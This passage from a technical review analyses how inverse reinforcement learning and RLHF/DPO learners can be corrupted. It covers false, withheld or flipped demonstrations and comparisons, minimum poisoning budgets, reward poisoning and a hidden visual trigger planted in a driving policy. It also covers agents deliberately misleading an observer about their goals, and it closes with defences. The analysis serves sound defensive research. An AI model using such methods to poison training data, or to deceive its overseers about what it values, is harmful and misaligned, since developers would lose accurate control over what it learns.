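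Leaving out demonstrations never rules out the true reward, because it only removes constraints. A learner shown only the bottom-middle path may infer reward weights of (−1, −1.5), cross the grey cell and lose 1.31, or it may infer (−1, −3) and lose nothing.

Hiding that path too, and showing only the one from the bottom left, is more harmful. In about 6% of the directions that remain, the penalty for grey is so small that the learner would stay in the grey cell forever, which loses 32.9. This rare outcome accounts for most of the average loss of 3.0. An attacker who shows only true paths can therefore do more harm on average than one who plants a false path. But the learner can at least detect that the reward is still uncertain, since a quarter of all directions fit what it was shown.

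Substitution gives no such warning, because the false path is consistent with the honest one, and together they leave about as few directions open as the complete honest lesson does. Every reward strictly inside the region they leave leads to the short cut, so the loss is 1.31 whichever one the learner chooses. The unrecorded obstruction has the same effect if the learner later acts in the original grid.

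If the attacker can't remove the honest path from the top right, the false path conflicts with it. One path requires w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ and the other w₁ ≥ 2.539w₀, so only the ray w₁ = 2.539w₀ remains, where the learner is indifferent between the two routes. The ray has no volume, so by Cakmak and Lopes's measure the learner would be completely certain, even though the demonstrations conflict. If the attacker adds another false demonstration, one that bumps into a wall in the grey cell before leaving, only the all-zero reward still fits, and every policy is optimal under it.

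A softmax learner doesn't rule out the true weights, but its best guess also shifts toward the ray. With α = 10, the two conflicting first moves are about 130,000 times as likely in its model under (−1, −2.539) as under the true weights. A second honest path from the top right would switch its best guess back to the detour, whereas a learner with hard constraints would stay on the ray no matter how many honest paths followed.

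### When a wrong reward does more harm than a wrong action

A learner that copies actions by behavioural cloning can repeat a wrong action, but one that infers a reward may adopt a wrong goal and plan how to reach it from states the demonstrations never covered.

Suppose the data consist of one honest demonstration, which goes from the bottom left up to the exit, and one false demonstration, in which the agent stays in the grey cell. The only rewards that fit have w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ between 0.1w₀ and 0, so the penalty for a grey cell is at most a tenth of the penalty for a white one. Under any reward strictly inside this region, the best plan from the top right, the bottom middle and the bottom right is to walk to the grey cell and stay there. If episodes start equally often in each of the five non-terminal cells, the reward learner's average loss is 26.6. A cloning learner that copies the actions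 it has seen and moves at random elsewhere has an average loss of 18.3, because it sometimes reaches the exit by chance from the three cells where the reward learner always heads for the grey cell.

The harm can grow in a new environment. Suppose a learner that has inferred (−1, −1.5) from the substitution attack has to choose between crossing five grey cells and going around them through ten white ones. It crosses the grey cells and loses 9.1 by the true weights, about seven times what it lost in the original grid. Even honest teaching doesn't guarantee a safe transfer. Skalse and Abate prove that with any of their three models, the reward inferred in one environment may have the wrong optimal policies in another, even if the transitions differ in only one state. With a corrupted reward, someone may also have chosen it for the environment where it will do the most harm.

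But learning a reward can also filter out errors that a cloning learner would copy. Suppose a learner sees one action in each of four cells: down in the top right, left in the bottom middle, up in the bottom left and, falsely, up in the bottom right. A cloning learner that starts in the top right alternates between down and up forever, and loses 5.9. A softmax learner finds no weights that explain the false move without making the other three less likely. Its best fit gives white cells a mild penalty and grey cells a much heavier one, so it treats the false move as a slip and takes the route an honest teacher would show from every cell.

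Errors in the inferred reward may also be harmless. A false demonstration that changed the inferred weights from (−1, −4) to (−1, −3) wouldn't change any action in the six-cell grid. An attacker therefore has to change the reward enough to change behaviour, using false demonstrations that some plausible reward can explain. A learner that infers a reward is safer than one that only copies actions if the false actions are isolated mistakes, but less safe if they consistently appear to serve some purpose.

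### True examples, false conclusion

The omissions in the table work even on a learner that draws no conclusions from what it doesn't see, but they work better on one that expects a helpful teacher. Given only the honest path from the bottom middle, Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL already tended to infer a mild penalty for grey. An attacker can exploit this by withholding the path from the top right.

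An extreme version of this learner is certain that its teacher has chosen the most informative path available. It rules out, rather than just disfavours, every reward for which the top-right path would have been more informative, and so concludes that w₁ ≥ 2.539w₀. For the milder rewards that remain, each path supplies one constraint, and the bottom middle is a reasonable place to start.

The learner has restricted the weights to 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀, the same region that the substitution attack produced with a false path. This region excludes the true weights, although every action the learner saw was correct. From the top right it will take the short cut and lose 1.31, whereas a learner that took the demonstration literally would have lost 0.69 on average. It will also be more confident, because trusting the teacher has reduced the share of directions still open from 12.5% to 6.5%. An attacker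 who can only choose which true demonstrations to pass on can therefore get the same result from this learner as an attacker who fakes demonstrations gets from a literal learner.

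## How much corruption it takes: theorems and experiments

In the six-cell grid, one false path was enough to make the learner take the short cut, but that learner treated every demonstration as a hard constraint and had hardly any other data. Brown and Niekum left malicious demonstrations to future work, and no published experiment appears to test an outsider corrupting some of an IRL learner's demonstrations. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes close with a teacher that acts at random 10% or 30% of the time, though this is noise rather than an attack. The evidence therefore comes from work on demonstrators who mislead an IRL observer about themselves, and on attacks against learners that train on comparisons or observed rewards, or that copy actions.

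### Demonstrators who mislead an observer

In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) study a system designed with the knowledge that an adversary is inferring its reward. Five simulated agents share a network, and the adversary tries to find the one whose work matters. The other four are decoys, whose rewards are 1% of the real agent's. The adversary watches 500 trajectories of 500 steps each and applies one of three methods: Abbeel and Ng's, maximum-entropy IRL, or maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network for the reward.

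To point the adversary at a chosen decoy, the system picks the policy π that maximises

return(π) − β·|x_π − x_decoy|².

Here x_π lists how often π takes each action in each state, x_decoy lists the frequencies that would suggest the false goal, and β is the weight on deception. The system could always have behaved honestly, so the return it gives up is at most β times the reduction in squared distance. The table gives results for the neural-network observer, with one real agent.

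| Aim of the deception | Runs out of 100 in which the observer picks the real agent | Return kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 or 100 | 100% |
| Make the observer pick any wrong agent (β = 0.4) | 0 | 98.04% |
| Make the observer pick a chosen decoy (β = 0.02) | 0 | 99.95% |
| Make the real agent and a decoy look equally important (β = 50) | 36 | 99.99% |

In the third row, the observer picked the chosen decoy every time, and the other two IRL methods also rated it above the real agent. But more deception isn't always better. When the only goal was to make the observer wrong, with β raised to 0.9, the observer picked the real agent in 42 runs, twice as often as by chance.

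This is direct evidence that a demonstrator who controls all the data can choose what standard IRL learners infer. The loss in return is small in large part because of the design, which lets the system change what the decoys do with little effect on its return. In the six-cell grid, a demonstrator with weights of (−1, −4) who takes the short cut to mislead a learner loses 1.31, about a third of the penalty she would incur on the honest route. With weights of (−1, −2.6), she is almost indifferent between the routes and loses only 0.05 by misleading the learner. The learner may then infer (−1, −1.5), and in the earlier choice between five grey cells and ten white ones it would lose 3.9, measured by her weights.

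Other work aims to leave the observer uncertain. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a radar whose adversary sends it probes and infers its hidden budget constraint from the responses. The true constraint has to satisfy a set of inequalities, much as true feature weights do, and an adversary has more confidence in an answer that satisfies them by a wide margin. The radar therefore changes its responses as little as it can while reducing the true constraint's margin by a chosen proportion, so that the constraint still fits the data, but only narrowly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to hiding a utility function.

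An outsider who controls only a share of the demonstrations has less power over such learners. All three of Kim and colleagues' IRL methods rely on the demonstrator's average feature counts. If a share p of the demonstrations is false, the average moves by p times the difference between the false and honest counts. Since the return is linear in the counts, a learner that matches the average exactly loses p times what the false behaviour loses. Suppose 2% of the demonstrations from the top right go to the grey cell and stay there, which loses 32.9 for a teacher with weights of (−1, −4). A learner that matches the average then loses 0.66. This follows from the definitions, and nobody has tested it as an attack, but it means that a single false path doesn't make a feature-matching learner fail, as it can with a learner that has hard constraints.

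A theorem in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits the harm. If some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual error from limited data. The theorem covers experts who are slightly and consistently wrong, but not experts who always choose the best action. It may not cover an attacker, who has no reason to stay close to the true reward.

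### The fewest false comparisons

The theory is further advanced for comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models, the learner first fits a reward to people's comparisons, which is IRL from comparisons, and then optimises a policy for that reward. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study how few comparisons an attacker can add to an honest dataset and still make the learner end up with a target policy. They assume the attacker knows the environment, the honest data and the learner's algorithm.

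They first describe the rewards that the attacker has to reach. As in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, the target policy only has to beat the policies that differ from it in one state, by at least a margin ε′. With S states and A actions, this gives S(A − 1) half-space constraints on the weights. Together they enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides. It is the behavioural equivalence class of the target policy with a strip along the boundary removed, so that no ties remain. If the target in the six-cell grid is the policy that takes the short cut, the polytope lies strictly inside 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀. (As printed, Nika and colleagues' formula compares only the features of single actions and omits where those actions lead, which is correct only when actions don't affect later states.)

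Next comes the learner. Let z be the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other one. The learner chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−w·z)) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where the second term penalises large weights. At the minimum, the pull of the comparisons balances the penalty:

λw = Σ z/(1 + exp(w·z)).

Multiplying both sides by w and writing x for w·z gives λ|w|² = Σ x/(1 + eˣ). The function x/(1 + eˣ) has a maximum of 0.278 at x = 1.28, where the learner gives the answer a probability of 78%. A comparison contributes less when x is small, because it has little effect on the weights, or when x is large, because the learner already gives the answer a high probability and learns little from it. Since each comparison contributes at most 0.278, an attacker without honest data needs at least λ|w|²/0.278 comparisons to produce the weights w. Nika and colleagues achieve this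 minimum, rounded up to a whole number, with identical comparisons whose feature difference points in the direction of w.

The attacker can do even better if the learner simply picks the best policy for its reward, because doubling or halving the weights doesn't change that policy. The attacker can then aim for very small weights inside the class, which takes only one comparison, and that comparison can even be true. Suppose the teacher's weights are (−1, −4), and the only comparison correctly ranks going straight up from the bottom left above reaching the exit through the bottom middle and the grey cell. The feature difference is (1.9, 0) − (2.629, 0.81) = (−0.729, −0.81), so the learner infers weights in that direction, with grey 1.11 times as bad as white. From the top right, the learner then takes the short cut and loses 1.31.

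### What honest data add to the price

When there are honest comparisons, the false ones also have to cancel their pull. Let w† be the weights the attacker wants and g the gradient of the learner's loss on the honest data at w†. Nika and colleagues' theorem says that |w†·g|/0.278 false comparisons, rounded up, are enough. They then bound this number by

((2n̄ + λ)/0.278) · (ε′²SA/σ² + |w̄|ε′√(SA)/σ).

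Here n̄ is the number of honest comparisons and w̄ the weights they would produce on their own. The quantity σ measures how well the features separate the target policy from policies that differ in one action. If two actions have nearly the same features, σ is small and the bound is large. For a given margin, the bound grows in proportion to the honest data, so it is closer to a share of the dataset than to a fixed number.

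However, the attack given in the theorem doesn't generally work. Its false comparisons all point in the direction of w†, so they can cancel the honest data's pull only if that pull lies along the same line. The attacker has to point them along g instead. This takes the same number of comparisons, but their feature differences may have to be much longer.

A comparison with a longer feature difference pulls harder on a learner whose weights are still small. The detour and the short cut differ by (2.285, −0.9), which has length 2.5. Staying on white cells forever and staying in the grey cell forever differ by (9, −9), which has length 12.7. A false answer to the second comparison therefore initially pulls about five times as hard as an honest answer to the first. The number of false comparisons is a poor measure of an attack's strength unless one also knows which comparisons the attacker can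 make.

Nika and colleagues assume that for every vector z, the attacker can find two trajectories whose features differ by z. For a language model, this means taking a prompt and a response and writing a second response whose features differ from the first's by any chosen vector, which nobody can do reliably. In the six-cell grid without an exit, every feature difference is a multiple of (1, −1), so the attacker cannot produce most vectors.

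### Learning a reward or adjusting the policy directly

RLHF usually penalises the learner, with weight β, for moving away from a reference policy, such as the language model before this stage of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of data without fitting a separate reward. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the preferred responses more likely relative to the reference. Nika and colleagues compare the two methods when each trajectory is a single response to a prompt and the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where ψ lists the response's features.

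With the penalty, very small weights are no longer enough. The learned reward has to be large enough to overcome the penalty, and the required size depends on β and on the distance between the target and the reference. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and a single feature is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The reference policy gives the first answer 1% of the time, and the attacker wants to raise this to 99%. The log-odds have to rise by 9.19, so the first answer's reward has to exceed the second's by 9.19β. The values in the table follow from the learners' equations with λ = 1 and no honest data.

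| β | Reward model, any feature difference available | Reward model, only the two answers available | DPO, any feature difference available | DPO, only the two answers available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 304 | 323 |
| 1 | 304 | about 90,000 | 304 | about 90,000 |

The bottom row shows how much the assumption about feature differences can matter. With β = 1, an attacker who can only repeat that the first answer beats the second needs about 300 times as many comparisons as one who can choose the pairs freely, because the learner soon expects that preference and stops learning from it. The attacker with free choice uses pairs that differ only slightly, so the learner remains unsure which answer is better.

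Nika and colleagues prove lower bounds only for DPO. Ignoring the tolerance for a near miss, the attacker needs at least

λ|θ† − θ_μ|²/0.278 − n̄

comparisons, where θ† and θ_μ are the parameters of the target and reference policies. The bound subtracts n̄ because all the honest comparisons might happen to help the attacker. In the example, 304 honest comparisons make it empty, and real preference datasets are much larger. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound needs a distant target or a small dataset, and consider this acceptable because targets often differ a lot from the reference.

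The paper concludes that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to reward-model learning as the target moves further from the reference. It bases this on the ratio of a lower bound for DPO to an upper bound for reward learning. But if both methods use the same features and there is no honest data, the distance cancels out. The reward weights have to be β(θ† − θ_μ), so DPO needs 1/β² times as many false comparisons at any distance. DPO's advantage in the table at β = 0.1 arises because the penalty λ applies to policy parameters in DPO and to reward weights in reward learning. With 100 honest comparisons and β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that DPO needs at least 0.31 times as many false comparisons as reward learning, which doesn't favour either method. The work is purely theoretical, so no experiment shows which method is more susceptible.

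### Flipping answers that are already there

An attacker who can't write new comparisons may still be able to reverse existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that, for DPO with the same kind of policy, reversing an answer changes the gradient of the learner's loss by a vector that doesn't depend on the current parameters. The original comparison pulls the parameters one way with a strength equal to the probability the learner gives to the opposite answer. Once reversed, it pulls them the other way with a strength equal to the probability the learner gives to the original answer. These probabilities add up to 1, so the total change is always βΔψ, where Δψ is the feature difference between the preferred response and the other one.

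The attacker has a fixed list of vectors, one for each comparison, and needs a subset whose sum cancels g†, the gradient of the honest loss at the target policy. Deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard in general, and there may well be none, since the attacker can't choose the feature differences. Yang and colleagues also give a simple lower bound. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so a flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least |g†|/(2β) flips. Because g† sums contributions from the whole dataset, duplicating every comparison roughly doubles it. The bound is therefore close to a fixed share of the data. The attacker must flip at least that share however large the dataset is, and an honest party can't raise it much by adding more of the same data.

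Nika and colleagues prove upper bounds, which grow with the original dataset, on how many comparisons an attacker must add. These bounds show that a certain number is enough, not that the attacker needs that many, and their lower bound on the number needed falls as the dataset grows. Yang and colleagues incorrectly cite them as showing that the attacker needs a number proportional to the dataset's size.

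Yang and colleagues show that the identity for flipped labels also holds in IRL when a learner fits a linear reward to comparisons, with the trajectories' feature difference in place of βΔψ. If 100 honest answers all compare the same two routes, the attacker has to reverse more than half of them before such a learner ranks the wrong route higher. Yang and colleagues also tested two methods for choosing flips, on synthetic data and on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and found that success depended heavily on the geometry of the available feature differences. An attacker who can flip a given number of labels may therefore succeed on one dataset and fail on another of the same size.

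### Changing rewards or the environment

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes rewards, and an attacker can falsify them. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formulates the attack as finding the reward closest to the original that makes the attacker's target policy the only optimal one. Rakhsha and colleagues also let the attacker change the transitions. They derived conditions under which an attack is possible, and lower and upper bounds on how much manipulation it requires. They concluded that under mild conditions an attacker can easily enforce any target policy.

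The amount of corruption needed depends on how strongly the agent prefers its original behaviour. An agent with weights of (−1, −4) in the top right of the six-cell grid prefers the detour by 1.31, so an attacker who gives it a reward of 1.4 for stepping left makes the short cut optimal. If the attacker can only interfere with movement, the step down has to fail about 74% of the time. For an agent with weights of (−1, −2.6), a failure rate of 9% is enough.

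The attacker can change a single reward in this way only because the agent records a separate reward for every state and action. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, so changing the reward in one place usually changes it elsewhere too. They call an environment attackable for a target policy if an attacker can make every no-regret learner follow that policy in almost all episodes while the average corruption per episode falls towards zero. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall from the best policy falls to zero over time.

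Their test is an optimisation problem. It looks for false reward weights, of limited size, that satisfy two conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action beats every other action by at least ε.
- The rewards for the target policy's own actions are the true ones.

The environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is above zero. The second condition allows an attack to succeed with little corruption. The attacker falsifies a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, which happens less and less often once the learner estimates that the target policy is best.

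A simplified version of the grid shows how an environment can resist. Suppose the attacker can change only the two weights and must keep them the same at every step. If the true weights are (−1, −1.5), the agent takes the short cut. To enforce the detour, the attacker reports a weight of −4 for grey. The detour touches only white cells, so the attack costs nothing once the agent takes it. If the true weights are (−1, −4) and the attacker wants the short cut, the second condition fixes both weights, because that route passes through both kinds of cell. The attacker would have to falsify rewards in every episode. In this grid it is cheap to scare an agent away from grey and expensive to lure it in. (The theorem itself lets the weights vary from step to step, which gives the attacker more room.)

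Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call environments that fail the test "intrinsically robust". The term is stronger than their proof supports, because they need only one no-regret learner that resists to show that an environment isn't attackable, and their argument uses a particular standard algorithm. When the largest ε is exactly zero, the argument covers only attacks of the form that their test describes. They also learned approximately linear features for several standard reinforcement learning tasks, and report that poisoning was much harder where the test predicted robustness. They note that a prediction based on learned features isn't guaranteed to hold for the original task.

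An IRL learner doesn't observe rewards, so these amounts of corruption don't transfer directly. The limit imposed by the features still applies, because no data can teach a learner a policy that is optimal under none of the rewards it can represent. In the six-cell grid, no weights make it strictly best both to go round the grey cell from the top right and to pass through it from the bottom middle on the way to the exit. An agent that prefers to pass through the grey cell from the bottom middle must find it less bad than a white one, so it has no reason to go round it from the top right. The polytope for that policy is therefore empty, and an attacker can't teach the policy to an IRL learner with these two features. A cloning learner would copy both actions.

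### Poisoned demonstrations for a cloning learner

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest experiment on poisoned demonstrations. Its co-authors include Brown, who worked with Niekum on SCOT. The learner drives a simulated racing car from images of the track and chooses between five actions, including accelerating. An automated expert trained by reinforcement learning supplies the demonstrations.

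The attacker leaves the expert's actions unchanged and adds a small visual mark to some of the images in which the expert accelerates. The policy can then learn to associate the mark with accelerating, so that anyone who can put the mark in front of the car can make it accelerate. Kalra and colleagues altered 5% of the images in which the expert accelerates, or 2.31% of the whole dataset.

| Training data | Average reward in ordinary driving | How often the policy accelerates when it sees the mark |
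|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 841.28 | 30.80% |
| Altered, conspicuous mark | 838.99 | 96.45% |
| Altered, less conspicuous mark | 836.56 | 80.35% |

The unaltered policy already accelerates on 31% of these images, so the conspicuous mark raises that rate by about 66 percentage points, not 96. The difference of 2.3 in reward between the first two rows is about as large as its standard error, so a tester who compared the two policies in ordinary driving would have no reason to suspect either.

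Such tests miss the problem because they measure average reward over situations where the mark never appears, so the policy's behavior when the mark is present doesn't affect the average. Adding more ordinary test drives only measures the same average more precisely. The training data also look right action by action, because every recorded action is what the expert did. Ordinary reward began to fall only when the attacker had marked more than 70–80% of the images paired with acceleration. At 100% it collapsed, presumably because the policy then associated accelerating with the mark and not with the road.

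To cause a crash, the conspicuous mark must also appear at the right moment, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. With up to 100 appearances per test, average reward fell only from 833 to 795 when the mark appeared at random moments. It fell to −4,732 when the mark appeared at moments when the policy assigned almost all probability to other actions. Timing clearly matters, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The simulator normally deducts 0.1 per frame, so an average that low probably reflects cars that got stuck and kept losing points for tens of thousands of frames.

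Kalra and colleagues claim too much when they describe their work as the first study of dataset poisoning in imitation learning. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) had already defined a setting in which an adversary can replace any share of the data below half with arbitrary values, and *Divide and Repair* (2023) also dealt with adversarial demonstrations. They may well be right in their narrower claim to be the first to study attacks on cloning that leave the actions correct and plant a hidden trigger. Their evidence comes from one game, one type of neural network and an attacker who could edit the images freely.

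Nobody seems to have tried such a trigger on an IRL learner, and the result would depend on what the learner's reward function can represent. A linear reward on hand-picked features, such as the colours of cells, can't represent the mark, but a neural network that computes the reward from images could detect it. Even so, if the reward just adds one term for the road and another for the mark, the mark won't change the car's behaviour, because the car can't influence whether it appears and every action earns the same bonus. To control the car, the mark has to change the value of an action or of its consequences, for instance by making the reward for high speed larger while the mark is visible. A reward that depends on both the image and the action could represent this directly.

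Ordinary tests can also miss corruption that involves no trigger. In the six-cell grid, a learner that has inferred (−1, −1.5) instead of (−1, −4) goes wrong only when it starts at the top right. If one test in a hundred starts there, its average loss is 0.013, which would be easy to miss.

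## Detecting corrupted teaching and limiting its effect

SCOT keeps a teaching set small by leaving out demonstrations that add no new inequalities. In the six-cell grid with weights of (−1, −4), only one demonstration, a path from the top right, therefore supplies the inequality w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. Anyone who replaces that path controls the learner's estimate of how bad grey cells are, and no other demonstration conflicts with the replacement.

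### What repetition buys

The teacher has to repeat the top-right demonstration, because adding honest demonstrations from the other four cells doesn't solve the problem. None of those four shows whether grey is bad enough to justify a detour, so if the top-right path is false, all five together still leave 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀, which leads to the short cut.

This counting argument follows from the half-space constraints and is not taken from a paper. Suppose 2f + 1 genuine demonstrations support each inequality the learner needs. If an attacker can replace at most f demonstrations in total, at least f + 1 genuine ones remain for each inequality and outnumber the false ones. If the attacker can only add f demonstrations, f + 1 genuine ones per inequality are enough to outnumber them. If the attacker can only remove f, then f + 1 are also enough, because at least one remains.

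A simple majority vote can fail when a false demonstration implies an inequality that no honest demonstration supports or contradicts. For example, three honest paths from the top right never enter the grey cell, so one false path that stays in that cell would establish w₁ ≥ 0.1w₀ by one vote to none. The learner should instead accept an inequality only if at least f + 1 demonstrations imply it. At most f demonstrations are corrupted, so at least one of those must be honest, and every accepted inequality is therefore true. The inequalities the learner needs still meet this threshold.

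To tolerate one false demonstration, the teacher with weights of (−1, −4) has to show three paths instead of one. A teacher with weights of (−1, −1.5), who otherwise needs two different paths, has to show six. In Brown and Niekum's 9 × 9 grids, tripling SCOT's set would bring it to about 51 state-action pairs. SCOT chose more pairs, 67, when it kept redundant inequalities, but they offer less protection because an inequality that follows from the others can't replace one that an attacker has reversed.

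Repetition works less well against an attacker who controls a share of the data rather than a fixed number of demonstrations. If the set consists of k different demonstrations, each repeated equally often, the attacker needs to corrupt only half the copies of one, which is 1/(2k) of the total. If k is 17 and each demonstration is essential, that is about 3%, however many copies the teacher makes.

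The count requires only that no more than f demonstrations are false. The demonstrations don't have to be independent, but independence makes that limit believable. If each demonstration independently has a 10% chance of being false, the majority is false 2.8% of the time with three demonstrations and 0.9% of the time with five. If all of them come from one hurried person, or pass through one file that an attacker can edit, the chance of a false majority stays at 10%. A learner with an outdated map will also misread every demonstration in the same way.

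Collecting the votes through different channels can make them more independent. As Larian and colleagues interpret these signals, a demonstration from the top right, a correction from the short cut to the detour, and a comparison of the two routes each imply w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The correction and the comparison don't imply w₀ ≤ 0, so the teacher would also need two short demonstrations from the bottom left. This takes five signals instead of three, but an attacker would have to get into more than one channel.

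### Learners that expect some errors

A learner that treats the teacher as fallible can tolerate errors without counting votes. In Bayesian IRL, the parameter α controls how fallible the learner assumes the teacher is. The table compares the true reward, with weights (−1, −4), to an alternative with weights (−1, −1.5), and shows how strongly one first move from the top right favours one over the other.

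| α | An honest move (down) favours the true weights by | A false move (left) favours the alternative by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 11,500 to 1 | 515,000 to 1 |

A lower α limits the damage from a single lie, but it also weakens honest evidence. At α = 1, the learner needs about ten honest moves to learn as much as it would from one at α = 10.

Honest demonstrations usually outweigh scattered errors, but coordinated false demonstrations all show the same wrong action in the same state. Once they outnumber the honest demonstrations in that state, the learner treats that action as correct, even if the false demonstrations are a small share of the whole dataset.

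Another approach explicitly models errors as rare events of any size. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites an earlier paper on the subject, *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*. In a simple version, not taken from that paper, the teacher follows the softmax rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four actions at random. Every action then has a probability of at least 1.25% under any reward, which caps the influence of a single move. With α = 10, an honest first move favours the true weights by 76 to 1, and a false one favours the alternative by 77 to 1.

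The cap matters when the numbers of honest and false moves are close. Given four honest moves and three false ones, the ordinary softmax learner with α = 10 prefers the false alternative to the true weights by 8 to 1, while the learner that allows for errors prefers the true weights by 74 to 1. But with three honest moves and four false ones, the learner that allows for errors prefers the false alternative by 79 to 1, so it strongly favors whichever weights most of the moves support.

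The same idea applies to learning from comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* cites a paper by Bukharin and colleagues (2024) on this problem, *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. To see what an allowance for errors can achieve, consider the learner that Nika and colleagues analysed, which reacts most strongly to the answers it finds least plausible. Suppose honest answers have already brought its weights to (−1, −4), and an attacker adds one of two false answers:

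- If the answer ranks staying in the grey cell forever above staying on white cells forever, it pulls on the weights with a strength of 12.7.
- If it ranks the short cut above the detour, the strength is 1.9.

If the learner assumes a 5% chance that someone has reversed any given answer, the pull of the absurd answer falls to almost zero, but the pull of the plausible one falls only to 1.5, so an attacker who knows this will choose plausible lies. The assumption also does little at the start of training, when the weights are near zero and the learner gives no answer a low probability.

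### Robust averages and repaired trajectories

Some defences try to keep false data from affecting the result without identifying which data are false. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* uses a "median of means", which in its basic form divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A false item can corrupt only the block that contains it, so the median remains reliable as long as more than half the blocks are clean. The paper proves that, even if a constant fraction of the data are arbitrary outliers, the error shrinks with more data almost as it would for behavioural cloning on clean demonstrations. It also reports competitive results on continuous-control benchmarks.

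The method learns a policy rather than a reward, but the same technique could protect an IRL learner that matches average feature counts. In an earlier example, such a learner lost 0.66 when 2% of the demonstrations from the top right stayed in the grey cell. If it divides 100 demonstrations into five blocks of 20, the two false demonstrations can affect at most two blocks. The median grey count across the blocks is then zero, and the loss disappears.

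More corruption requires smaller blocks. If a share p of the demonstrations is false, each block must contain fewer than 1/(2p) demonstrations to guarantee that most blocks have no false ones. That allows 24 demonstrations per block when 2% are false but only two when 20% are, and averages over two demonstrations are unreliable when honest behaviour varies. The method can't work with a minimal teaching set, because such a set has nothing to average.

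*Divide and Repair* deals with demonstrations that an attacker has altered only in part, and tries to save the rest. It starts with a set of trajectories that someone has guaranteed to be clean. It then takes four steps:

1. Cut the clean and the suspect trajectories into two or three equal parts.
2. Compare each suspect part with the clean ones by how many state-action pairs they share and by their Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back.
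3. Use a trained classifier to accept or reject the part on the basis of these two measures. Overrule a rejection if the demonstration earns nearly as much reward as a clean one, since an unusual path may be a good new way to do the task.
4. Clone a separate policy for each part, and chain the policies together.

The tests used LunarLander, a simple game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The attacker altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the trajectories, and 30%, 60% or 90% of the actions in each altered trajectory. Even without repair, altering 30% of the trajectories hardly affected the cloned policy. Altering 60% or 90% of them lowered the median reward from about 270 to between 218 and −549. After a two-part repair, the median was between 261 and 277.

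The repair contributed little to this recovery, which came almost entirely from the trusted trajectories. In 12 of the 18 tests with heavy corruption, the method rejected both halves of the suspect trajectories, and the reward afterwards was always 268.76, presumably what the trusted trajectories achieve on their own. In the other six tests, the method kept one half, and the average reward was 270.4.

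The classifier correctly labeled 75% of whole trajectories and 69% of half-trajectories. The theory offers limited reassurance about its mistakes, because the theorem that a much worse policy must produce trajectories differing from clean ones by more than some threshold is proved only with the threshold set to zero, which the proof describes as losing no generality. With a threshold above zero, an attacker could change a single action at a crucial moment and stay below it. According to the paper, attackers may inject a few wrong moves at key states and will probably adapt to the classifier. An IRL learner would also have trouble with the third step because it doesn't know the true reward.

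### Demonstrators who admit their limits

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the assumption that any demonstrator is perfect. Each demonstrator k instead comes with a declared limit ε_k on how far it falls short of the best behaviour. The learner keeps every reward under which

(best possible return) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ ε_k for every k.

If all the limits are true, the learner never excludes the true reward.

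In the six-cell grid, suppose the learner knows that a white cell has a reward of −1. It sees a detour from the top right with a limit of 0, which requires w₁ ≤ −2.539, and a short cut with a limit of 1.4, which requires w₁ ≥ −4.09. The short cut is a bad demonstration, but it narrows the range without excluding the true value of −4, and every value strictly between the bounds leads to the detour. If the person who took the short cut instead declares a limit of 0, only w₁ = −2.539 remains, as it did when a learner with hard constraints saw both paths. An attacker therefore has to lie about the limit as well as the path, which is not much harder.

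The method can work even when every demonstrator is far from optimal, but every seriously wrong reward must be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. The paper gives a formal condition under which this happens. Its experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew about only one of them. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible under the learned reward, so zero is ideal.

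| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set with declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Of the 20 demonstrators, 19 walk past any given portal. Maximum-entropy IRL fits one reward to all the data, so the error most of them share dominates. This result is the clearest experimental evidence that softer likelihoods don't tolerate errors that many demonstrators share. A majority vote would fail for the same reason. The feasible-set method does better because it doesn't treat walking past a portal as proof that the portal is useless.

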